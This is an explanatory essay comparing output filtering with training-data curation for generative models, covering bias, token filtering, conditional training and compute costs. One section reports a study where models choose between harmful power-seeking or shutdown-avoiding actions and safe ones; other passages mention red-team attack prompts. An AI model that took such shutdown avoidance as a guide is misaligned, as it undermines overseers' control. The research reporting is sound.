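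The team found a similar gap between tweets in African-American English and tweets in what they call White-Aligned English. The original model already predicted the African-American tweets worse, with a loss of 5.53 against 4.77, probably because this dialect makes up only 0.07% of the documents in C4. Filtering widened the gap. Perspective API scores 27.9% of the African-American tweets above 0.5 but only 15.4% of the others, so a filter based on it will remove more of the text in African-American English.

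The classifier also distorted the evaluation. When the strictest model continued the tweets, 22% of the African-American prompts and 14% of the others led to at least one continuation that the classifier scored as toxic. Human raters found no clear difference between the two groups of continuations. A developer who trusted the scores might tighten the filter and remove more of the dialect.

### Why a biased selector can look harmless

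An output filter can be just as biased, but the loss per token may barely reflect it. Welbl and colleagues prove this for rejection sampling that always accepts unflagged text and accepts flagged text with a small probability $\varepsilon$. This $\varepsilon$ is the minimum chance of accepting any text, not the share of samples that pass.

By the earlier formula for filtering, a text with original probability $p(y)$ and acceptance chance $c(y)$ ends up with probability $q(y) = p(y)\,c(y)/Z$, where $Z$ is the acceptance rate. Since $c(y)$ is at least $\varepsilon$ and $Z$ is at most 1, $q(y)$ is at least $\varepsilon\,p(y)$. Taking logarithms and dividing by the length of the text, $L$ tokens, gives

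$$-\frac{1}{L}\ln q(y) \;\le\; -\frac{1}{L}\ln p(y) - \frac{\ln \varepsilon}{L}$$

The filter therefore raises the loss per token by at most $-\ln(\varepsilon)/L$. The penalty for rejection applies only once and is averaged over all the tokens in the text.

Suppose a model writes biographies of 500 tokens, one in five is about an actress, and a badly biased selector flags all the actress biographies. If the selector accepts a flagged text with probability $\varepsilon$ of one in 100 million, only about one in 400 million delivered biographies will be about an actress. Yet the loss on actress biographies rises by at most 18.4/500, or 0.037 per token, which is less than the average rise of 0.05 that the mildest data filter caused on C4. Making these biographies another 10,000 times rarer would add only 0.018. If the selector never accepted a flagged text, the loss on them would be infinite,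 although users would notice no difference.

Welbl and colleagues estimate that plain best-of-4 selection raised the loss by at most 0.09 to 0.13 across six groups of Wikipedia sentences. The selector may still treat the groups unequally, even though these limits are small and similar. A stricter filter, with a pass mark of 0.01 and no four-try limit, gave upper limits of 0.21 for sentences about European Americans and 0.30 for those about Hispanic Americans and actresses.

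Curation has the same problem, because in the ideal case it gives the same distribution and could hide the same bias. So although a large gap between groups is evidence of bias, a small one isn't evidence of fairness. To check for bias, a developer can generate many texts and count how often each group appears before and after filtering.

### Curation instead of rejection for images

DeVries, Drozdzal and Taylor (2020) argue in *Instance Selection for GANs* that curating the training data makes better use of a model than rejecting its bad pictures afterwards. They reason that a model spends training time and capacity learning from unusual photographs, even though a later filter will discard most of the resulting pictures.

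The data filter records the features that an image classifier detects in each training picture. For each class, such as red foxes, it fits a multidimensional bell curve to these features and keeps the most typical pictures. The most typical foxes face the camera in similar close-ups, while the least typical are partly hidden or appear from odd angles.

The team then trained BigGAN, an image generator, on all of ImageNet and on the more typical half of each class. At 128 by 128 pixels, curation improved the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the features of generated and real pictures, from 11.5 to 9.6 (lower is better). Training time fell from 14.8 to 3.7 days on the same eight graphics processors. But recall, the share of real pictures that resemble something the model generates, fell from 0.66 to 0.50.

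The two models were also trained with different batch sizes, 2,048 pictures per update for the original and 256 for the curated one, because larger batches made the curated model worse. The smaller batches may account for part of the saved time, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the data.

Experiments with smaller pictures give cleaner evidence, because all the models used the same settings. A model trained on everything had an FID of 21.4. Training on a random half gave 22.8, but training on the typical half gave 12.6, so the choice of pictures mattered and the smaller number didn't help. In a longer run, the researchers varied how much they kept:

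| Share of pictures kept | FID (lower is better) | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 17.2 | 0.66 |
| 70% | 12.0 | 0.64 |
| 40% | 9.1 | 0.60 |
| 20% | 12.4 | 0.49 |
| 10% | 19.2 | 0.33 |

DeVries and colleagues used features from the same classifier to choose the pictures and to calculate FID, which they acknowledge may have helped their method. When they chose the pictures with four other trained networks instead, FID was between 14.1 and 16.7, worse than 12.6 but still well below 21.4, so the shared classifier probably explains only part of the improvement.

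None of the experiments tested rejection sampling, so they don't show that curation works better. The closest comparison was with truncation, which restricts the random numbers that start each picture so that the results are more typical. Truncation and curation together gave more realistic pictures than either alone. The researchers expected rejection methods to combine with curation in the same way, but didn't test this. They could easily have designed a direct comparison by having the original BigGAN generate twice as many pictures, scoring them with the same bell curves and keeping the better half.

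Much of the difference between these results and DeepMind's, where strict filtering made the model worse, comes from the measures used. Loss per token penalises a model for anything it can't predict, while FID can improve when pictures become more realistic, even if they also become less varied. In both studies, the curated model covered less of the original data. For the illustration model, this kind of filter would probably discard the rare pictures of runners from overhead. DeVries and colleagues warn that their method can amplify bias by discarding rare examples, and suggest balancing the data before filtering.

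### Recent work on toxic text

Shao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Detoxification for LLM*, rewrite toxic training texts instead of deleting them. Their program has a language model rephrase each text while avoiding tokens favoured by a second model trained on hate speech. It generates several versions and keeps the one that best combines low toxicity with closeness to the original meaning. The method therefore uses output selection to prepare data for curation.

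The researchers fine-tuned four existing models on the rewritten texts and compared them with methods that steer generation token by token. They again measured how often at least one of 25 short texts was toxic, but with different prompts and the Detoxify classifier. Fine-tuning lowered the figure for GPT2-XL from 0.54 to 0.18, compared with 0.42 and 0.48 for two steering methods. For LLaMA2-7B, fine-tuning lowered it from 0.59 to 0.16, compared with 0.46 and 0.45.

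The fine-tuned models wrote less varied text. In GPT2-XL, a measure of word-pair variety fell from 0.43 to 0.22, although accuracy on a general knowledge test fell by only one percentage point. Detoxify also helped choose the rewritten texts, which could have favoured the method. But in a separate test, choosing among three versions instead of taking one left the toxicity figure almost unchanged, at 0.28 against 0.26. Most of the improvement came from avoiding tokens to which the hate-speech model assigned higher probability.

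All four models in Shao and colleagues' experiment had already been pretrained on ordinary data, although the researchers present their method as removing toxicity at its source. The experiment therefore compares steering with a later form of curation. It did not include an output filter that judges finished texts.

Saglam and Kalogerias (2026), in *Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything*, tested only methods that work while the model is running. Their method generates a continuation and scores its toxicity with Perspective API. If the score is too high, the method slightly changes the numbers that represent the prompt inside the model and generates another continuation. Like rejection sampling, it stops at the first text that passes, but it changes the model's distribution between attempts.

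The test used 1,199 especially difficult prompts, with three continuations for each. For a version of GPT-2, the share of prompts with at least one toxic continuation fell from 63.9% to 0.3%. Such a low figure is unsurprising, because the program stops only when the classifier used for evaluation rates the text as acceptable or when it runs out of attempts. The method also reduced toxicity as scored by Detoxify, a separate classifier, which is stronger evidence that it works.

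The six competing methods all steered the model or changed its token probabilities, so the study doesn't show whether resampling would have worked as well. For Llama 3.1 8B, each adjustment requires 17 continuations, so a natural comparison would be best-of-17, which draws 17 outputs and keeps the best. It might do poorly in the main experiments because they used a low temperature, which makes the model choose its most probable tokens nearly every time, so repeated samples would be very similar.

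Perspective API has also changed, so Saglam and Kalogerias rescored all the competing methods instead of using published figures. For the same reason, we can't meaningfully compare a new output filter's scores with the 2021 scores for DeepMind's data filters.

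## Which method gives finer control?

Output selection gives finer control over who receives what, because a selector can apply a different rule to each user and request. Curation can give finer control over the material itself, down to removing single words from a document, but everyone who runs the resulting weights gets the same model. The better choice also depends on whether the developer wants to remove a subject, change the model's tendencies, or adjust the mix of its outputs.

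### From whole documents to single tokens

Selectors usually evaluate single answers, and most data filters evaluate whole documents. Because the text already exists, a data filter can also evaluate much smaller pieces without the distortion caused by blocking a word like "malaria" while a model is generating a sentence.

Filtering whole documents is coarse because a model can learn a subject from short passages in texts about something else. One of the documents that Rathi and Radford used to train their data filter is about hydroponic farming and mentions E. coli and salmonella only in passing. A document filter must either keep the remark about infections or discard the farming information with it. Radford and other researchers found that the language model GPT-2 learned some basic French from occasional short quotations in its English training documents.

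Rathi and Radford therefore filtered individual tokens. They couldn't afford to train models large enough to show dangerous abilities, so they used medicine as a stand-in for the unwanted ability and biology as the neighbouring subject to keep. They trained models with between 61 million and 1.8 billion parameters on educational web pages, and compared three kinds of filtering:

- Document filtering deletes every page that a classifier rates as medical.
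- Loss masking leaves medical tokens in the text as context, but the model gets no training signal for predicting them.
- Token removal also replaces each medical token with a neutral marker, so the model never sees it.

In the sentence "The nurse inserted the catheter and closed the curtain", loss masking leaves the words about the catheter in the context from which the model learns to predict "curtain", while token removal replaces them with markers.

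The researchers labelled tokens using a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a language model's internal signals into thousands of features that each respond to a certain kind of text. Other language models described these features and picked out 600 medical ones. A token counted as medical if it strongly activated at least two of them. The researchers then extended the label to neighbouring tokens that activated at least one, so that it could cover a whole phrase such as "insert the catheter". Labelling all the training data this way would have taken too much computation, so they used the labels to train a much smaller classifier. It uses the text on both sides of each token, because a word like "virus" can belong to medicine or to computer security.

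In tests on models with 521 million parameters, token filtering harmed performance on biology less than document filtering did when both reduced performance on medicine equally. In the largest models, token removal made learning medicine over 7,000 times less compute-efficient, meaning that the filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with less than one seven-thousandth of the computing power. Document filtering made learning medicine about 30 times less compute-efficient.

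The 7,000 figure is probably less certain than the ranking. The researchers increased the training data in proportion to model size, so the largest model needed roughly 870 times as much computation as the smallest. A factor of 7,000 exceeds that range, so it seems to depend on extrapolating the trend to models smaller than 61 million parameters.

Token filtering also appeared more precise in exam results. After either kind of filtering, the 1.8-billion-parameter models scored close to guessing on two sets of medical exam questions. The models with token filtering did worse than the one with document filtering on one of these sets and on a separate medical test, but equally well on the subjects they were meant to keep. Token filtering slightly lowered biology scores and had no visible effect on subjects further from medicine.

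The researchers also asked the models health questions that people commonly search for. The text of their paper gives a tenfold drop in correct answers after token filtering, but a caption gives a drop of up to 20-fold. One answer described bone cysts as a type of bacteria.

Token removal also made the missing knowledge harder to restore. Retraining the largest model to the unfiltered model's level in medicine took 13 times as much text after token removal as after RMU, a method that suppresses knowledge in an already trained model. Compared with RMU, it took 3 times as much text after loss masking and 1.5 times as much after document filtering.

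Filtering individual tokens requires good labels, though not perfect ones. In experiments that flipped some labels at random, even a small increase in errors made filtering much less effective. Removing more tokens can compensate for a poor classifier if the developer can train a larger model, but it also lowers performance on everything else. Classifiers trained on labels for whole sentences or documents were only slightly worse at judging tokens, so a developer may not need to label every token.

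A more basic problem is that the classifier identifies tokens about medicine, which aren't always the ones a model learns medicine from. A passage on interpreting test statistics might help a model with diagnosis even if it contains no medical terms.

### Does a model have to know bad content to refuse it?

A developer who removes medical text from the training data wants the model to refuse questions about bone cysts rather than invent answers. Some researchers doubt that a model can reliably refuse questions about a subject it has never learned to recognise.

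The evidence for this concern comes mainly from studies of toxic text. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) cites a study by Longpre and colleagues, which found that filtering out toxic text made models worse at identifying toxicity and at most kinds of question answering. Li and colleagues tested whether training a model on more toxic text makes it easier to detoxify later. They trained models with about a billion parameters on a fixed amount of clean web text, and added text from 4chan in proportions from 0% to 25%. 4chan is an online forum whose posts they treated as almost entirely toxic.

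They expected the extra text to help because of how a model stores concepts. Each concept corresponds roughly to a direction in the model's internal signals. A model has more concepts than dimensions to store them in, so some directions overlap. If $v_i$ is the direction of concept $i$, with length 1, its entanglement is its largest overlap with any other concept:

$$E_i = \max_{j \ne i} |v_i \cdot v_j|$$

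An entanglement of 0 means that a developer can change a concept without affecting any other, and 1 means that the concept shares its direction with another. In a toy model with 12 concepts in four dimensions, a rare concept became less entangled as the researchers added examples of it. If toxicity overlaps with discussion of religion because the model has seen little toxic text, steering the model away from toxicity would also change what it writes about religion.

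The table shows the results for steering, with toxicity scored from 0 to 100 on two sets of prompts. The last column is the loss per token on ordinary web text.

| Training data | Steering | ToxiGen prompts | RealToxicityPrompts | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | None | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
| Clean | Weak | 36.3 | 24.8 | 2.63 |
| Clean | Strong | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 |
| 10% toxic | None | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
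| 10% toxic | Weak | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| 10% toxic | Strong | 2.6 | 7.1 | 3.23 |

The toxic data made the unsteered model more toxic, but weak steering then reduced its toxicity below that of the clean model at almost the same loss. Steering at full strength compares less favourably because the lower toxicity comes with a much higher loss. Above 10% toxic data, the steered models' toxicity began to rise again.

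The benefit varied with the later training method. After direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, the model pretrained on clean data scored 38.9 on ToxiGen and the one pretrained with 10% toxic data scored 27.5. After fine-tuning on good examples alone, the scores were much closer, at 39.3 and 37.6. Li and colleagues also attacked the strongly steered models with 200 prompts designed to draw out harmful text. The attacks succeeded 46% of the time against the clean model and 38.5% of the time against the model pretrained with toxic data, a gap that could be due to chance.

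Rathi and Radford describe both Li's and Longpre's findings as evidence that filtering makes correct refusals harder to teach. But Li and colleagues measured the toxicity of generated text, not refusals. Rathi and Radford tested refusals directly by training their largest models to refuse health questions and answer ordinary ones, then testing them on new questions of both kinds.

The model trained with token removal refused health questions twice as often as the unfiltered model did, and hardly ever refused ordinary ones. The model trained with loss masking refused health questions slightly less often than the unfiltered model did. The model trained with document filtering refused ordinary questions almost as often as health questions.

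Rathi and Radford think the results differ from those on toxicity because a model only has to detect unfamiliar text to refuse medical questions. Toxic text mostly consists of familiar words, and a model trained on few abusive uses of them has little data for learning to tell those uses from ordinary ones. In a further test that supports this explanation, their larger filtered models could tell medical from non-medical tokens nearly as well as unfiltered ones, but were worse at telling neurology from infectious disease. A developer who filters out both subjects therefore can't expect the model to treat them differently later.

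The size of the filtered unit must matter as well as the target, because document filtering also removed medical content but made refusals less accurate. The weaker result for loss masking suggests that it also matters whether the model sees the unwanted tokens as context. Filtering toxic text token by token and then training the model to refuse abusive requests would help separate these explanations.

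The evidence so far favours removing a subject from the training data if it has its own vocabulary, and keeping some examples of behaviour that depends on how people use ordinary words. Requests for the heron logo could be of either kind. If the company's name is rare, a curated language model that screens prompts for the illustration service might easily learn to refuse it as unfamiliar. But a request for "a striped wading bird as a shoe emblem" contains only familiar words, so the model would need some knowledge of the logo to detect the problem.

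### Keeping bad data and labelling it

A developer can also keep the unwanted text in the training data and mark it as unwanted. In conditional training, a program scores each piece of training text and puts a "good" or "bad" marker in front of it. The model learns what kind of text follows each marker. When someone uses the model, the developer's software supplies the "good" marker before the model writes.

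If the model fits its training data perfectly and each continuation has one label, the model's outputs after the "good" marker follow the filtered distribution given earlier, with the probability of a "good" label in place of $A(x,y)$. Conditional training therefore aims for the same outputs as deleting the bad data, but the model can still learn grammar and facts from the bad text. The developer can also choose the marker for each request. For example, a content moderation team could use the "bad" marker to generate test cases for its classifier.

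In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (2023), Korbak, Shi and colleagues compared this method with plain filtering on toxic text, personal information, and Python code that breaks the language's style guide. Their models were small even for the time, with 124 million parameters and 3.3 billion tokens of training data. To filter, they discarded the documents with the worst average scores and repeated the rest to keep the amount of training the same.

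Conditional training reduced the average toxicity score of the model's texts from 0.0141 to 0.0011. It also did better than filtering on personal information, though filtering did best on code style. On both of these tasks, however, the filtered model's distribution was the furthest from that of a much more capable model. The researchers treated this distance as a sign of lost general ability.

Results on direct tests of ability were mixed. On LAMBADA, a word prediction test that DeepMind also used, conditional training gave slightly higher accuracy than ordinary training, while the other methods generally lowered it. On programming problems, only the filtered model matched the ordinary one when each had 100 attempts.

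Conditional training and filtering differed in more than whether they kept the bad data. Conditional training labeled single sentences or lines of code, while the filter removed whole documents. Korbak and colleagues found that labels worked much better on sentences than on documents, so the smaller unit may explain part of conditional training's advantage. A filter that removed only the bad sentences would have been a closer comparison.

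Learning the labels from the start also worked better than adding them later. A model trained normally on the first half of the data and with labels on the second half scored 0.0018 for personal information, compared with 0.0013 for a model trained with labels throughout (lower is better). An automated attacker still found prompts that made every model produce bad text, and its success kept growing over ten rounds.

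Li and colleagues tested two other ways of labelling toxicity in the training data, adding to each text either its toxicity score or a sentence stating whether it is toxic. These lowered the clean model's toxicity on ToxiGen from 41.4 to 22.0 and 19.0, respectively, but on RealToxicityPrompts only from 31.2 to 28.3 and 30.1. A label may therefore be a weak control when the prompt strongly encourages toxic text.

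Labelling has another disadvantage if the developer publishes the weights, because anyone who downloads them can supply the "bad" marker or leave it out. Deletion gives less flexible control but takes more effort to reverse, as O'Brien and colleagues found for scientific knowledge.

### Changing a tendency by adding examples

Deleting training data gives a model no example of what to do instead. This matters when the goal is to influence a tendency, such as whether an AI system accepts being shut down. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) studied whether models pick up such tendencies from what people write about AI.

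Researchers trained four models, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 500 billion tokens of web text, followed by 50 billion tokens of longer and higher-quality material. The first model used the unfiltered data. For the second, the researchers removed most discussion of AI and of hostile non-human minds, which affected 9.3% of the documents in the first phase. The other two used the unfiltered data plus artificial documents that described AI systems behaving either well or badly in difficult situations. These documents made up about 1% of the total.

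The test described such situations and offered two actions, one of them harmful but useful for gaining power or avoiding shutdown. Some questions were drawn from articles, and the artificial documents covered the same scenarios. Other questions were drawn from textbooks. The team wrote no documents for these, so they test whether the effect carries over to new cases. The table gives the share of harmful choices before any fine-tuning.

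| Training data | Article questions | Textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Unfiltered, plus examples of bad behaviour | 51% | 40% |
| Unfiltered, plus examples of good behaviour | 9% | 6% |

Filtering helped, but adding good examples for the model to imitate helped much more. Doing both worked about as well as adding good examples alone. Tice and colleagues point out that their good examples often describe an AI that considers the harmful action and rejects it, whereas the filtered data contained almost no examples of an AI facing such a choice.

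The difference lasted through fine-tuning. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the fine-tuned model that had seen good examples chose the harmful action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the unfiltered model. The model that had seen extra bad behaviour also ended up better than the unfiltered one. Tice and colleagues suggest this may be the effect Li and colleagues described, in which a model with more exposure to a fault is easier to correct.

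Adding the good examples late gave much of the same benefit as including them throughout. When the team added them only in a further 1 billion tokens at the end of pretraining, the fine-tuned model made harmful choices 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% for a model trained on them throughout. The models trained on good examples scored two to four percentage points lower on average in general tests.

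A model answering at random would make the harmful choice 50% of the time, so the unfiltered model's 45% is weak evidence of a settled preference. Choosing between two written options also differs from acting over many steps with real tools, which these models were too small to do. The team couldn't afford to repeat the training with other random seeds. Still, the gap between 31% and 9% is large, and the textbook questions show that the model hadn't just learned the answers to particular scenarios.

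A selector can reject a harmful answer, but some tendencies are hard to see in a single answer. For example, if a model flatters its users, each answer may look like ordinary politeness. The selector would need to compare many conversations to detect that the model agrees with everyone.

### Properties of many outputs together

Diversity is also a property of many outputs together. Suppose the illustration model draws women in 10% of its pictures for the prompt "a ceo", and the developer wants 50%. A pass-or-fail test on each picture would not reject any of the pictures for showing a man, because none of them is wrong on its own.

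The selector can instead accept some pictures at random. To raise the share of one group from $p$ to $s$, it accepts every picture of that group and accepts each other picture with probability

$$a = \frac{p(1-s)}{(1-p)s}$$

Here $a$ is about 11%, and the program draws an average of five pictures ($s/p$) for each one it delivers. If the customer receives several pictures at once, the program could also draw 16 and deliver the four that differ most. Both methods need a selector that can recognise the relevant differences.

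Curation can set the share of pictures with a given trait in the training data. *Interactive Curation of Datasets for Training and Refining Generative Models* (Ye, Dong and Peers, 2019) describes a system that lets a user do this without writing down a rule. The user sees 20 pictures at a time and marks each as a match, not a match, or undecided. The program trains four classifiers on the answers, then looks for pictures on which the classifiers disagree and which differ from those already shown. When the user stops, the combined classifiers sort the whole collection, and an image generator trains on the pictures that match. The published examples, which include rusted metal, bedrooms with twin beds and happy faces, took about 12 to 35 minutes to curate.

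Choosing the pictures to label in this way made better use of the user's time. In tests on faces, with 600 labels, the system recognised an average of 62% of the wanted pictures when it wrongly accepted 1% of the others. With the same number of labels on randomly chosen pictures, it recognised 41%. The share recognised varied widely with the criterion, from 95% for people with glasses and no moustache to 21% for chubby people with oval faces.

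The user can also ask for a particular mix. In two demonstrations, Ye and colleagues set the share of bluish and other cold-coloured wood textures to 25% and the share of babies among portraits to 50%. A generator doesn't copy the proportions of its training data exactly, so the program measures the result and overcorrects. If the user wants 50% and the model produces 40%, the next round of training uses 60%, and so on until the share is close enough. The experiments used GANs, but the correction needs only a classifier and a model the developer can keep training.

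Both methods can also reduce diversity by accident. Korbak and colleagues found that the words across a model's texts became slightly less varied after conditional training and, to some extent, after filtering. A developer who checks only whether each output is acceptable wouldn't notice the change.

### Different rules for different users

Ye and colleagues' system can follow each user's taste, but it needs a separately trained model for every new criterion. Restrictions outside the weights can differ between users of a single model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), published on 1 September, describes one such language model, which has two versions with identical weights, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Anyone can use Fable 5.1, which has extra safeguards in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5.1 has looser safeguards and is available only to people and organisations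 the company has vetted.

The rules can also differ by subject. At release, vetted life scientists could have the biology safeguards relaxed, while a similar programme for the cyber safeguards was still to come. Token filtering couldn't provide separate rules for each subject in Rathi and Radford's experiments, because their models had trouble distinguishing between two removed subjects. Rathi and Radford suggest that a developer could instead train a filtered model for the public and an unfiltered one for trusted users, but the developer would then have two sets of weights.

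Fable 5.1 checks each conversation for cybersecurity content in two stages. A small detector uses the model's internal signals to flag traffic that seems related to cybersecurity. A separate language model then examines the flagged traffic, and the two results together determine whether the conversation is blocked. If it is, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead in most products.

The safeguards have a large effect on what users receive. In one test without safeguards, Mythos 5.1 wrote working attacks on a version of the Firefox browser in 245 of 250 attempts. Anthropic says that Fable 5.1 is no more useful for such tasks than Opus 4.8, because the safeguards consistently activated during its cyber tests. The company also acknowledges that it chose a wide safety margin, so Fable 5.1 blocks some harmless requests. Control by user and subject can therefore still fail to separate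 harmless requests from harmful ones within a subject.

Only part of this system may count as output selection. Anthropic describes the cyber safeguards as applying to conversations and doesn't say whether a finished answer alone can trigger a block. *Behold Mythos!*, a deeplearning.ai article, describes classifiers for the previous version, Fable 5, that flag users' prompts, which would be control over requests rather than outputs. In either case, the cyber safeguards work like a pass-or-fail filter that provides a substitute answer after a fail, and they don't choose the best of several samples.

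Because these safeguards sit outside the weights, the company can also change them after release. At its launch in June 2026, Fable 5 had a hidden safeguard that limited its help with building advanced AI models, partly by rewriting prompts and steering the model's internal signals. According to thezvi's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Anthropic reversed this within 48 hours after a strong negative reaction. Anthropic's change log in the Fable 5 system card confirms that the revised safeguard sends such requests to an Opus model.

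## What does each cost, and when does retraining pay?

Output selection adds a cost to every output the model delivers, while retraining on curated data has a large one-time cost. Retraining is therefore cheaper only if the model delivers enough output before the developer's criterion changes again. The amount needed depends mainly on how many samples the selector throws away.

### Counting operations

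We can compare how much computation the two methods need by counting arithmetic operations. A language model with $N$ parameters performs about $2N$ operations for each token it generates, roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter. Training takes about three times as many per token, because it also involves computing how to adjust each parameter. Training on $D$ tokens therefore takes about $6ND$ operations.

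Best-of-n generates $n-1$ samples that the customer never receives. If the model delivers $T$ tokens in total, the extra samples cost as much as retraining from scratch when

$$2N(n-1)T = 6ND, \qquad \text{so} \qquad T = \frac{3D}{n-1}$$

Model size doesn't affect the comparison, because a larger model increases the compute for training and generation by the same factor. O'Brien and colleagues trained their models on 550 billion tokens. For a model like theirs, the extra compute for best-of-4 equals the compute for retraining after 550 billion delivered tokens. For best-of-16, this happens after 110 billion.

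At an acceptance rate of $a$, rejection sampling draws $1/a$ samples on average for each one it delivers. It therefore rejects $(1-a)/a$, which takes the place of $n-1$:

$$T = \frac{3D\,a}{1-a}$$

The last column of the table assumes a service that delivers a million answers of 500 tokens each day.

| Selection method | Wasted samples per delivered sample | Delivered tokens at break-even | Time to break-even |
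|---|---|---|---|
| Rejection, 2% accepted | 49 | 34 billion | 2 months |
| Best-of-16 | 15 | 110 billion | 7 months |
| Best-of-4 | 3 | 550 billion | 3 years |
| Rejection, 50% accepted | 1 | 1.65 trillion | 9 years |
| Rejection, 95% accepted | 0.05 | 31 trillion | 172 years |

When a fault appears in one sample in 20, rejecting the faulty samples costs far less than retraining the model to remove the fault. If only one sample in 50 is acceptable, generating and rejecting the others costs as much as retraining within about two months.

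Selection takes relatively more compute for image generators that work by removing noise. In training, the network usually processes each picture at a single noise level, but it may have to run 50 times to generate one. Training on a billion pictures then takes about as much compute as generating 60 million. Best-of-4 would use that much extra compute after delivering 20 million pictures. If the illustration model draws the heron in 5% of its pictures, rejecting those pictures would use that much after about 1.1 billion deliveries.

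These figures apply only if retraining removes the fault completely. If it only raises the acceptance rate from $a$ to $a'$, and the developer rejects the remaining bad samples, each delivered sample takes $1/a - 1/a'$ fewer draws on average. Raising the rate from 95% to 99% gives a break-even point of 39 trillion tokens, compared with 31 trillion for complete removal. With DeepMind's strictest data filter, about a quarter of the toxic text in responses to toxic prompts remained, so partial removal is the more realistic assumption.

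### When a training run is due anyway

Developers often train a new model for other reasons, such as to add recent data. Curation then adds only the computation needed for filtering. O'Brien and colleagues counted about $2.6 \times 10^{20}$ operations for their most compute-intensive filter, or 0.83% of the $3.14 \times 10^{22}$ they needed for training. For their model of 6.9 billion parameters, best-of-4 would use as many operations as that filter after 6.4 billion delivered tokens, or 13 days at the rate in the table.

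Taking 0.83% of the break-even figure of 550 billion tokens would give only 4.6 billion. The difference arises because the team measured a training cost of $8.32ND$ rather than $6ND$. The measured cost was higher because their program saved memory by discarding some intermediate results and recalculating them later. Using it raises every break-even figure in the table by 39%.

Even when filtering the training data is the only extra expense, rejecting outputs is still cheap if faults are rare. At an acceptance rate of 95%, the cost of the rejected samples would match the cost of the filter only after about 360 billion delivered tokens, or two years of the same service.

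Most of the cost of filtering came from building the filter. About 68% went on a large language model that labelled documents and wrote extra examples for the classifier, and 2% on training the classifier. Running the finished filter over all the training data took the remaining 29% or so, which was about a quarter of one percent of the cost of training the model. A developer who keeps the same criterion can therefore filter the next model's data much more cheaply, but changing the criterion requires new labels.

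Filtering can also reduce the computation needed for training if the developer doesn't replace the removed data, as the shorter training time in the GAN study suggests. O'Brien's team repeated some documents after applying the strong filter. If they had instead trained once on what was left, they might have saved around 8% of the computation, assuming the removed documents were of average length, but the model would have had less text to learn from.

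### What the operation count leaves out

The selector needs computing power too, and it has to read the good samples as well as the bad ones. If it is a language model with $S$ parameters that reads each sample once, the break-even point for rejection sampling becomes

$$T = \frac{3D\,a}{(1-a) + S/N}$$

At an acceptance rate of 95%, a selector one tenth the size of the generator lowers the break-even point from 31 trillion tokens to about 10 trillion. A selector as large as the generator lowers it to 1.5 trillion, because checking the samples takes about 20 times as much compute as replacing the bad ones. For best-of-4, the same large selector lowers the break-even point from 550 billion tokens to 236 billion. Rejecting rare faults therefore takes little compute only if the selector is small, or if a quick check sends just the doubtful samples to a larger one.

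If the retrained model still produces enough faulty outputs that the developer needs the selector, retraining doesn't save the cost of running it. Both methods also need people to define the criterion and label examples, as well as tests on fresh material. But a new model needs much broader testing than a new selector, because retraining can change the model's answers to any prompt.

Users also have to wait longer. Many chat services display text as the model writes it, but a selector that judges finished answers prevents this. At 50 tokens per second, the user waits ten seconds for the start of a 500-token answer. With enough processors, best-of-n can generate its samples in parallel and adds little further delay. Rejection sampling usually generates samples one at a time, so at an acceptance rate of 95%, one user in 20 waits at least twice as long, and one in 400 at least three times as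 long.

Two jobs with equal numbers of operations can also take very different amounts of computer time. O'Brien and colleagues trained each model in about five days on 128 H100 graphics processors, which is about 15,600 processor-hours. Their filtering run took a day and a half on 80 of the same processors, or 2,880 processor-hours. Filtering therefore took 18% as much processor time as training, although it used less than 1% as many operations. One likely reason is that the keyword search runs on ordinary processors, which may have left the graphics processors idle part of the time, and a developer who rents the whole cluster pays for that idle time too.

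Generation also often uses hardware inefficiently, because the processor must fetch the model's weights from memory for every token. If generation used the hardware only a fifth as efficiently as training, best-of-4 would need only 110 billion tokens, instead of 550 billion, to use as much hardware time as retraining. Best-of-n can partly make up for this by generating all the samples for a prompt together, so that each fetch of the weights serves the whole batch, and by processing the prompt only once.

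The largest omission may be that retraining needn't start from scratch. The same formulas apply to any later training run if $D$ is the number of tokens in that run. O'Brien's models used 50 billion tokens in their final phase of training, so repeating only that phase takes as much compute as best-of-4 does over 50 billion delivered tokens. Fine-tuning on a billion tokens takes as much compute as best-of-4 over one billion, which the service in the table delivers in two days. At an acceptance rate of 95%, selection would use as much compute as that fine-tuning only after delivering 57 billion tokens, which would take almost four months.

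Of the alternatives to selection, fine-tuning competes best on cost. Tice and colleagues greatly reduced their model's harmful choices by training it on a billion extra tokens at the end of pretraining. But a developer who fine-tunes may lose the main advantage of retraining from scratch, which is that the removed knowledge is hard to restore.

### When the criterion changes

The developer may have to pay for retraining again each time the criterion changes, so the model must reach the break-even point before the next change, not just within its lifetime.

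Suppose a company revises its rules every three months, perhaps because a brand changes its logo or a regulator issues new guidance. The service in the table delivers about 46 billion tokens per quarter. Over that period, rejecting 5% of samples costs about 0.15% as much as retraining from scratch, best-of-4 costs 8%, and best-of-16 costs 41%, not counting the selector. Retraining would be cheaper than best-of-4 only if the service delivered more than about 6 billion tokens a day, 12 times its current volume. The company could also save its changes for an annual training run, but it would need a selector to enforce them until then.

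A selector can also apply the new rule sooner. If the selector is a list of forbidden words, an employee can change the list in minutes. If it is a language model that follows written instructions, the employee can rewrite the instructions. A classifier needs new labelled examples and a little training. O'Brien's small classifier needed about $6 \times 10^{18}$ operations, which would take a single H100 three hours at the speed reached when training the main models. The classifier's training was probably slower, because the team used higher numerical precision. Labelling and testing would still take most of the time.

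Curation requires the same changes to the classifier, followed by filtering and retraining. For O'Brien's models, filtering about 500 million documents again would take a day and a half, and training would take another five days before testing could begin. These times are short because the models are small. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, put the largest current training runs at around $5 \times 10^{26}$ operations, about 16,000 times as many as for O'Brien's models.

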